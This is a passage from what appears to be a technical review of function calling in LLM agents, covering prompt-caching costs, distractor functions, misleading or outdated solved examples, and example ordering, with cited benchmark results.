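| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 94.2 |
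| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.8 | 91.6 | 97.7 | 94.8 |

All four models improved, and the smallest improved most, which fits the earlier evidence that long menus hurt small models more. The experiment used fewer stages and better-matched examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

The larger saving came from switching models. Gschwind and colleagues estimate that a smaller model with the short prompt costs about 90% less than the long-prompt system. They describe its accuracy as comparable, but it may be slightly lower, since Granite 3.1 8B scored 94.0% with the short prompt and Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.4% with the long one.

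The short prompt also caused a new kind of error. One user wanted to split full names into two columns and capitalise the first letter of each name. The classifier matched the capitalisation request to a stage that selects the first rows of a table, and the keyword search found nothing better. The stage for modifying values was therefore missing from the prompt, and most models returned only the stage for splitting.

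### Prompt caching

Providers charge less for input tokens they have processed recently. This discount can change which prompt is cheapest, and the costs given so far don't include it.

To read a prompt, the model computes intermediate values for each token, and these depend on all the tokens before it. With prompt caching, the provider stores the values for the beginning of a prompt, called the prefix. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the stored values and charges a reduced rate for that part. *TurnCost* (2026) expresses the resulting bill as

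```
cost = Σ over turns of ( cached tokens × cached price
                       + new input tokens × input price
                       + output tokens × output price )
```

Some providers also charge extra to store a prefix. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store it for five minutes, and each use restarts the five minutes at no extra cost. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the normal price for storage on GPT-5.6 and later models, with a minimum of 30 minutes. Reading costs 0.1 times the normal price, or 0.05 times on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

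If ten requests share a prefix, the first stores it in the cache at 1.25 times the normal price, and the other nine read it from there. If each read costs 0.1 times the normal price, the total is 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of processing the prefix once, compared with 10 times without caching.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching on web research tasks with four models. With 10,000 tokens of instructions, caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. With 50,000 tokens, it cut GPT-5.2's cost per session from $0.253 to $0.029. These figures exclude the cost of the warm-up calls that stored the prefixes, so a system that has to store its own prefixes would save somewhat less.

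#### A fixed long menu or a changing short one

If reading cached tokens costs 5% of the full price, the 47,000 tokens of schemas for 200 functions cost as much as 2,350 tokens at full price, the same as the schemas for ten functions without caching.

The next table applies Claude Opus 5.5's rates to the ten-turn office task. It expresses each cost as the equivalent number of full-price input tokens and excludes output.

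| Prompt | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 200 functions, not yet stored | 493,500 | 85,500 |
| 200 functions, stored by an earlier task | 493,500 | 27,900 |
| 10 functions and 2 short examples, fixed for the task | 49,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 functions and 2 trajectories, fixed for the task | 207,000 | 36,800 |
| 10 functions chosen again at every turn, 2 short examples | 49,000 | 49,000 |

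The cheapest option is to choose a short list of functions once and keep it for the whole task. Choosing a new list at every turn costs more than including all 200 functions in a cached prefix. Anthropic's prompts begin with the function definitions, followed by the instructions and then the conversation, so changing one definition loses the caching discount on everything after it. A retriever that updates the list at each step, like the one Patel, Belli and colleagues designed for phones, could therefore be expensive with a hosted model.

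*Toollery* (2026) found a similar effect in practice. A full library of about 450 functions took 87,074 tokens per request, but 98.9% of them came from the cache, and the input cost $0.000749. Ten retrieved functions took only 2,196 tokens, but the selection kept changing, so 14.4% came from the cache, and the input cost $0.000819. The difference in cost was too uncertain to show which option was cheaper. With caching turned off, the ten functions cost 97.5% less than the full library.

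Caching made it cheap to include the full library in the prompt, but the model still had to choose from all of its functions. In the same test, the model wrote the right call for 84.0% of requests with ten functions and 78.7% with the full library. It also answered faster with ten functions, averaging 2.3 seconds instead of 3.8. Caching also doesn't raise the limit on prompt length, so Rai's plain configuration would still fail with 2,000 functions.

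#### Keeping the discount

Providers let developers change the available functions without changing the prefix. With OpenAI, a developer can keep the full list in the prompt and specify which functions the model may call at each turn. OpenAI's search feature adds the schemas it finds to the end of the prompt. Anthropic lets developers add a function in a later message on models that support it.

Solved examples usually differ from one request to the next, so they should come after the functions and instructions that all requests share. On the first turn, the provider then charges full price, plus any storage fee, only for the examples, and it can read them from the cache on later turns too. Removing old results from the history saves tokens but can lose part of the caching discount, because the provider can't reuse anything after the first changed token (*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*,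 2026).

Even a trivial change has this effect. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that put the current time, down to a fraction of a second, at the start of its instructions. No two prompts began the same way, so the program never got the discount on the instructions and documents that followed. The developer fixed this by including only the date.

Zhang and colleagues examined 120 caching faults in ten popular open-source agents. In ten cases, the program wrote the same content differently each time, for example by listing items in a different order. In another case, a program rebuilt its instructions at every turn, which raised costs by about 75%. Of the 120 faults, 108 caused no error, because the model gives the same kind of answer with or without the cache. Developers can check for such faults because providers report how many tokens came from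 the cache, but 23 of the 120 faults were mistakes in how the agents counted or displayed those figures.

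## How do the functions and examples in the prompt mislead the model?

Even when the prompt contains every function a request needs, other material in it can lead the model to make a wrong call. The table lists the main causes, with an example of the mistake each could cause on the out-of-office request.

| Cause | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Two functions do nearly the same thing | Using a function for shared mailboxes on the head's personal account |
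| A function has the right subject but does something else | Emailing the head of design about automatic replies |
| A function's input does not exist yet | Calling `set_auto_reply` with an invented account identifier |
| One description is more persuasive or comes earlier in the list | Taking the first of two similar functions without comparing them |
| A similar past request had a different workflow | Copying an example that ends in `send_email` |
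| An example contains specific values | Turning on the reply for Tom Reed's account |
| An example is wrong or out of date | Using an argument name that the developer has since changed |

Researchers have used function-calling tests to measure how the functions in a prompt mislead the model. Much of the evidence about examples comes from text classification or other kinds of agents.

### Similar functions, or just more of them?

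A longer list of functions usually adds both more text and more functions that resemble the right one. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, ran a test that helps separate these two effects. They trained three Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights for function calling, then tested them on about 4,000 requests whose original lists averaged five functions. They kept the needed functions in each list and filled it to a fixed size from a pool of 1,568, adding either random functions or those whose descriptions were most similar to the descriptions of the needed functions.

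The table shows the success rate of the 8-billion-weight model, which scored 79.0% with the original lists, and the average prompt length in tokens.

| Functions | Similar: success | Similar: tokens | Random: success | Random: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.4% | 3,693 | 73.1% | 4,614 |
| 50 | 36.6% | 8,522 | 67.5% | 11,064 |
| 100 | 36.0% | 14,483 | 60.3% | 17,177 |
| 150 | 31.4% | 20,609 | 58.4% | 23,635 |

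The model did worse with 20 similar functions than with 150 random ones, even though the random list made the prompt more than six times as long. Prompt length therefore can't explain the gap between similar and random functions. When the prompt listed 20 functions, that gap was 30 to 32 points for all three models.

Going from 20 to 150 functions lowered accuracy by another 10 points with similar functions and 15 with random ones. These later losses are harder to interpret because requests whose prompts exceeded the context limit dropped out. Only 443 requests remained with 150 random functions, compared with nearly all 4,000 at 20. The lists of similar functions also became less similar as they grew, because the closest matches went in first.

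Some of the choices scored as wrong may have been acceptable. Zhan and colleagues scored calls against a reference answer, and they don't describe removing other functions that could do the same job. In a pool of real services, the function most similar to the reference answer may also be correct. The 30-point gap therefore probably overestimates how often similar functions caused a real failure.

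A model can choose between similar functions only if it has information that distinguishes them. Every request in ToolBottleneckBench came with a label that identified the right functions, and 128 near-duplicates hardly affected the configurations that stayed within the output limit. Naming two functions `set_personal_auto_reply` and `set_shared_auto_reply` helps only if the request or an earlier result shows whether the account is personal or shared.

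Clearer function descriptions also help. Guo and colleagues' rewritten descriptions raised success on multi-step requests by 11 points. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) notes that the benefit was especially clear with large sets of functions.

### Right subject, wrong action

In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) added functions that were related to the right one but did a different job. They took 200 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, had a language model write related requests, and had another model write a function for each of those. They then removed any new function that was too close to an original. This raised the average number of functions in the list from 2.7 to 5.6.

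One user asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. With the longer list of functions, a model called one that returns the whole league table instead of the one that takes a team's name. A person could still find the answer in the table, but it was the wrong function for the request.

All nine models lost accuracy with the longer list, by between 1% and 8% of their original scores. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 97.5% to 96.5%, or two more failed requests, and Granite 3.1 8B fell from 94.5% to 87.0%, or 15 more. Depending on the model, 23% to 71% of the failures with the longer list were calls to the right function with wrong argument values. These percentages are based on few cases, since Qwen2.5-72B failed only seven requests in total.

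Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor also reworded the requests without changing the lists, and scores fell by 8% to 19%. Most of that drop seems to come from a fault in the scoring. For example, a request about the humidity in "Miami,Florida" became one about "Miami,FL", and the models passed "Miami, FL" to the function. The benchmark accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL". Mismatched argument values accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors on reworded requests. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning, which would fix the test without changing the model, but they didn't try it.

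When no available function fits the request, small models call the one closest to it in topic and invent the missing arguments, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Training them on cases where a function looks suitable but isn't reduces the problem.

### Keeping only functions that lead to the goal

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, use one filter against both wrong actions and calls that come too early. Each function gets a short contract stating which pieces of information it needs and which it produces. For the office functions, the contracts could be:

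| Function | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| `find_department` | department name | department identifier |
| `get_head` | department identifier | employee identifier |
| `list_email_accounts` | employee identifier | account identifier |
| `set_auto_reply` | account identifier | reply switched on |
| `send_email` | employee identifier | message sent |

The filter also needs a goal, here "reply switched on", and a record of what the agent already knows. If s is the set of known items, g the goal, and a function i needs the set Rᵢ and produces Eᵢ, then

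```
function i can run if    Rᵢ ⊆ s
after it runs            s becomes s ∪ Eᵢ
the task is done when    g ⊆ s
```

A program tries every possible single call, then every sequence of two calls, and so on, until it finds one that reaches the goal. It shows the model only the first function in that sequence. After the model calls that function, the program updates s and searches again.

At the start, the agent knows only the department's name, so `find_department` is the only function that can run. Once `get_head` returns the employee identifier, every function except `set_auto_reply` can run, including `send_email`. A filter that checks only whether inputs are available would show all four. The full filter shows only `list_email_accounts`, because it is on the shortest path to the goal.

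#### A test with 100 invented functions

Babu and Iyer tested the filter on 102 tasks involving calendars, emails and files, with 100 invented functions and fixed results. In one task, the user wants to move a dentist appointment to 4 pm. The model should call `search_events` to get the appointment's identifier and then `update_event`. The distractors include `create_event`, which would add a second appointment, and `delete_event`.

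The table averages four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, and two from Amazon, Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro Preview.

| Functions shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| All whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
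| All on the shortest path to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next one on that path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Short lists chosen by keyword did worse than the full list, at least partly because they could leave out the function the model needed next. Missing functions can't explain the 65% result for the list limited to functions whose inputs are available, since that list should always include the right next step. One possible explanation is that hiding `update_event` until the model has the identifier it requires also hides the reason to look up that identifier.

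The two versions that follow the path to the goal did equally well, so the benefit came from removing functions that don't lead to the goal. Hiding later steps added almost nothing. Calls that changed something too early were rare even with all 100 functions visible, at 0.03 per task. Nova 2 Lite made nearly all of these calls and still completed every task.

Nova 2 Lite also made 1.10 "wrong" calls per task with the full list, so a wrong call often added a step without making the task fail. Sonnet 4 completed every task without the filter. Most of the average gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rose from 48% to 94%.

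With only one function visible, the model only has to fill in the arguments. The 99% therefore reflects the contracts, which were correct by design, more than the models. The test also supplied each task's goal. In an office, something would have to translate the request into a goal such as "reply switched on" or "message sent", and a mistake there would hide the right function from the model. Babu and Iyer suggest showing extra functions when a call fails or the agent's state is uncertain.

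The method suits unseen functions because a developer can write a contract without any past workflows. A developer who changes the function list at every step can lose the caching discount, unless the provider lets them restrict the allowed functions without changing the prompt.

### Preferences unrelated to the task

When two functions do the same thing, models don't choose between them evenly. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models identical tools with different descriptions. Some edits to the description made a tool 7 to 11 times as likely to be used as the same tool with its original description. The order of the tools also mattered. GPT-4.1 chose the first-listed tool 80.2% of the time and the other 13.6%.

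Adding usage examples to a function's description also changed which function the model chose. This complicates Anthropic's advice to attach sample inputs to a function's definition. The samples can help a model write a call correctly, but if only one of two similar functions has them, the model may also call that function when it should call the other.

*BiasBusters* (2025) found that seven models chose some services more often than equivalent alternatives. The favourites differed somewhat between models, though most showed similar patterns. Rewording the system prompt changed which services the models favoured but didn't remove the bias.

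When two functions are truly equivalent, an arbitrary choice between them does not reduce accuracy, though it may matter to the companies that provide them. Accuracy is at risk when the functions are only nearly equivalent, because the model may choose one with a confident description over one with an accurate description. Descriptions that explain when to use a function, and when to use a similar one instead, give the model a better basis for choosing than descriptions that praise it. To check whether position affects the choice, a developer can repeat a test with the functions listed in a different order.

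### When the nearest example has the wrong workflow

Suppose the office's example pool also contains this one:

```
E  Request:   Send the head of design an out-of-office notice.
   Workflow:  dept = find_department(name="design")
              head = get_head(department_id=dept)
              send_email(to=head, body="I am away until Monday.")
```

Example E came from someone who was going on holiday and wanted the head of design to know. The new request, "turn on the out-of-office reply for the head of design", is for a different task but uses nearly the same words. Word-by-word matching might give E scores of 0.2 for "turn on", 0.9 for "out-of-office reply", and 1.0 each for "head" and "design" (these numbers are invented, like those in the earlier table). E's average would be 0.78, higher than the 0.60 for example A, which is about Tom Reed's automatic reply. If the prompt has room for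 only one example, the model sees E's workflow, which ends in `send_email`.

Agents tend to follow such examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that retrieve their own past solutions. One writes code to query hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. In all three, the more a retrieved request resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Following the stored output helps if it suits the new request and does harm otherwise.

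Two studies of other tasks examined copying more directly. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights on classification. They put the test question among six examples, with a wrong answer. For example, a prompt might say that a lime is gold and then ask what colour a lime is. Accuracy was lower than with six unrelated examples. The smaller models tended to repeat the wrong answer, while the larger ones relied more on what they had learned in training.

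When the models failed to recognise what kind of task they were doing, they copied the answer from the most similar example. Larger models did this more because they were better at spotting the similarity. A model may be in a comparable position when it calls a company's private function, because it learned little in training about what the function should do. No one has tested whether the same copying happens in function calling, and the models studied are old.

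Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example led to a different answer from following a rule implied by the whole prompt. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, a few showed no clear preference, and the rest preferred the answer that fitted the rule. The models that followed the rule were also more accurate in general. This test didn't involve function calling either, but it shows that copying remained common in 2026.

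Example E can help the model when paired with A, even though it can mislead on its own. Together, the two examples cover every part of the request and show all four functions the model needs. Including both might also help the model distinguish "send a notice" from "turn on a reply", which call for different actions. Set selection would choose this pair because adding A raises the invented match score from 0.78 to 1.00.

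### A misleading example or a missing one?

If a request fails with E in the prompt, there are two possible explanations. The model may have been able to solve the task until E led it astray. Or it may have needed help that E didn't give, in which case the retriever failed by not finding a better example. A developer can tell these apart by running the request three times:

- without examples
- with the examples the retriever chose
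- with examples a person chose

If the model succeeds without examples and fails with the retrieved ones, the retrieved examples misled it. If it fails both ways but succeeds with hand-picked examples, the retriever missed something useful. If it fails all three ways, the problem probably lies elsewhere, such as in a function's description. Each run should be repeated, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

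The earlier results from *TopoSem* show both problems. Examples chosen by embedding similarity lowered Claude 3.7's share of correct plans by nine points compared with no examples, so they must have turned some right answers into wrong ones. A better selection method raised the share by 20 points with the same pool, so choosing by similarity had also left out examples that would have helped.

### Copied calls and values

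An example can also mislead a model into copying its details. A model might follow A's two calls correctly but keep Tom Reed's account identifier. In MultiAPI, GPT-3.5 got exact values such as file paths right less often when the prompt contained examples. Copying from the examples could explain this, but so could other mistakes.

The clearest measurement of copying in function calling comes from failed calls rather than solved examples. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested five very small models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, after a call had gone wrong. The correct call usually differed from the failed one in a single argument name or value. Including the failed call in the prompt made the correct call about 74 times as probable on average, because the two share most of their text. But the failed call's probability rose even more, because the model could copy every token of it. Marking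 the call as failed widened the gap further.

Larger models may well handle error messages better, since many of the agents described earlier recovered from failed calls. But at least for models this small, the result is a reason to be careful with examples that show what not to do.

A harness can catch some values copied from the examples without using a language model. An account identifier should appear in the current request or in a result from the current run, so the harness can reject a call whose identifier appears only in an example.

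### Wrong and outdated examples

Many agents add their own completed tasks to the example pool, including some they got wrong. Xiong and colleagues measured the effect using 2,392 questions about hospital records. The agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 correct examples and retrieved four for each question.

| What entered the pool | Correct answers | Final number of examples |
|---|---|---|
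| Nothing new | 16.9% | 100 |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 2,411 |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4% | 1,881 |
| Attempts that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 1,012 |
| The same, minus examples with a poor record | 42.7% | 784 |

Adding everything to the pool made it 24 times as large but worked worse than adding nothing. In the driving test, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved requests but replaced their outputs with correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The errors in the outputs were therefore harmful, apart from any fault in the retrieval.

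The rule in the last row of the table deletes an example if the agent has retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average result of the tasks it was used for is too low. This can remove an example like E, whose workflow is correct but which the agent keeps retrieving for the wrong requests.

The rule depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. When a language model judged the attempts, deletion lowered success from 37.0% to 34.0% in the driving test and from 60.7% to 53.1% in the network test. The best results in the table used the known right answers, which a company would have to replace with human checks or automatic tests.

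Those deletions also show the weakness of similarity thresholds. The deleted examples were about as similar to the new requests as the ones that remained, so no minimum score could have separated them. A threshold like the one in TPTU-v2 can exclude examples that hardly match, but it would include E, which matches better than A does.

#### Lessons that repeat an error

Some agents store rules they have derived from past tasks, which saves space but can preserve a mistake. Suppose an office agent concludes from E that out-of-office requests need an email. It follows that rule in later runs, and the records of those runs then seem to confirm it. Deleting the rule doesn't help if the agent derives it again from the same records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

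Their remedy is to keep only the records of past runs (trajectories). For each new task, the agent derives temporary guidance from the trajectories or uses them directly, and it discards the guidance afterwards. They compared this with stored trajectories alone, stored rules alone, and both together, using three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Temporary guidance beat trajectories alone in all nine comparisons, by 1 to 13 points. Storing rules alongside trajectories did worse than storing trajectories alone in seven of the nine.

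The agent can derive guidance in several ways, including by contrasting a failed run with a successful one. This is the closest thing here to a test of contrasting examples, such as E beside A. But the agent switches between methods depending on what worked before, so the overall gain doesn't show how much the contrasts contributed. The tasks also used text commands in simulated environments, so the result may not carry over to function calling.

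#### Examples that were once correct

An example can also become outdated without anyone changing it. If a developer renames the `enabled` argument of `set_auto_reply` to `active`, the schema in the prompt shows the new name while every stored example still shows the old one. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* studies changes like this, which alter a function's interface but not what it does.

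A program can find such examples by checking each stored call against the current schemas whenever a function changes. This check misses examples whose calls are still valid but whose assumptions no longer hold, such as one that assumes every employee has a single email account. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* therefore proposes checking a past solution against the current situation and repairing only the steps that no longer work. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) replaces raw trajectories with short tips that state when they apply. A tip drawn from E could state that it applies to telling a colleague about an absence, not to changing a setting.

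### The order of the examples

Reordering the same examples can change a model's answers. *Order Matters* (2025) cites early experiments in which reordering changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. On tests of sentiment and news topics, accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best results of the time, depending on the order. Those studies date from 2021 and 2022 and used classification tasks, so current models may be much less sensitive to order.

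*OptiSeq* (2025) tries different orders of the examples and uses the model's own log probabilities to choose among the results. It was tested on writing the exact sequence of function calls for a request, using two collections of web services, ToolBench and RestGPT. Accuracy was 10.5 points higher on average than with randomly selected examples and 9.05 points higher than with top-k retrieval.

Another test used three examples per prompt, with the requests taken from one collection and the examples from the other. Well-ordered examples from the other collection could work better than examples from the requests' own collection in random or top-k order.

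However, the gain may not come entirely from the order. Three examples have six possible orders, so the method can give the model up to six attempts at each request. Choosing the most confident of several answers often helps even when the prompts are identical. The method also multiplies the number of model calls, which makes it hard to justify for a long trajectory. A developer can find out whether order matters by rerunning a sample of requests with the examples in reverse order.
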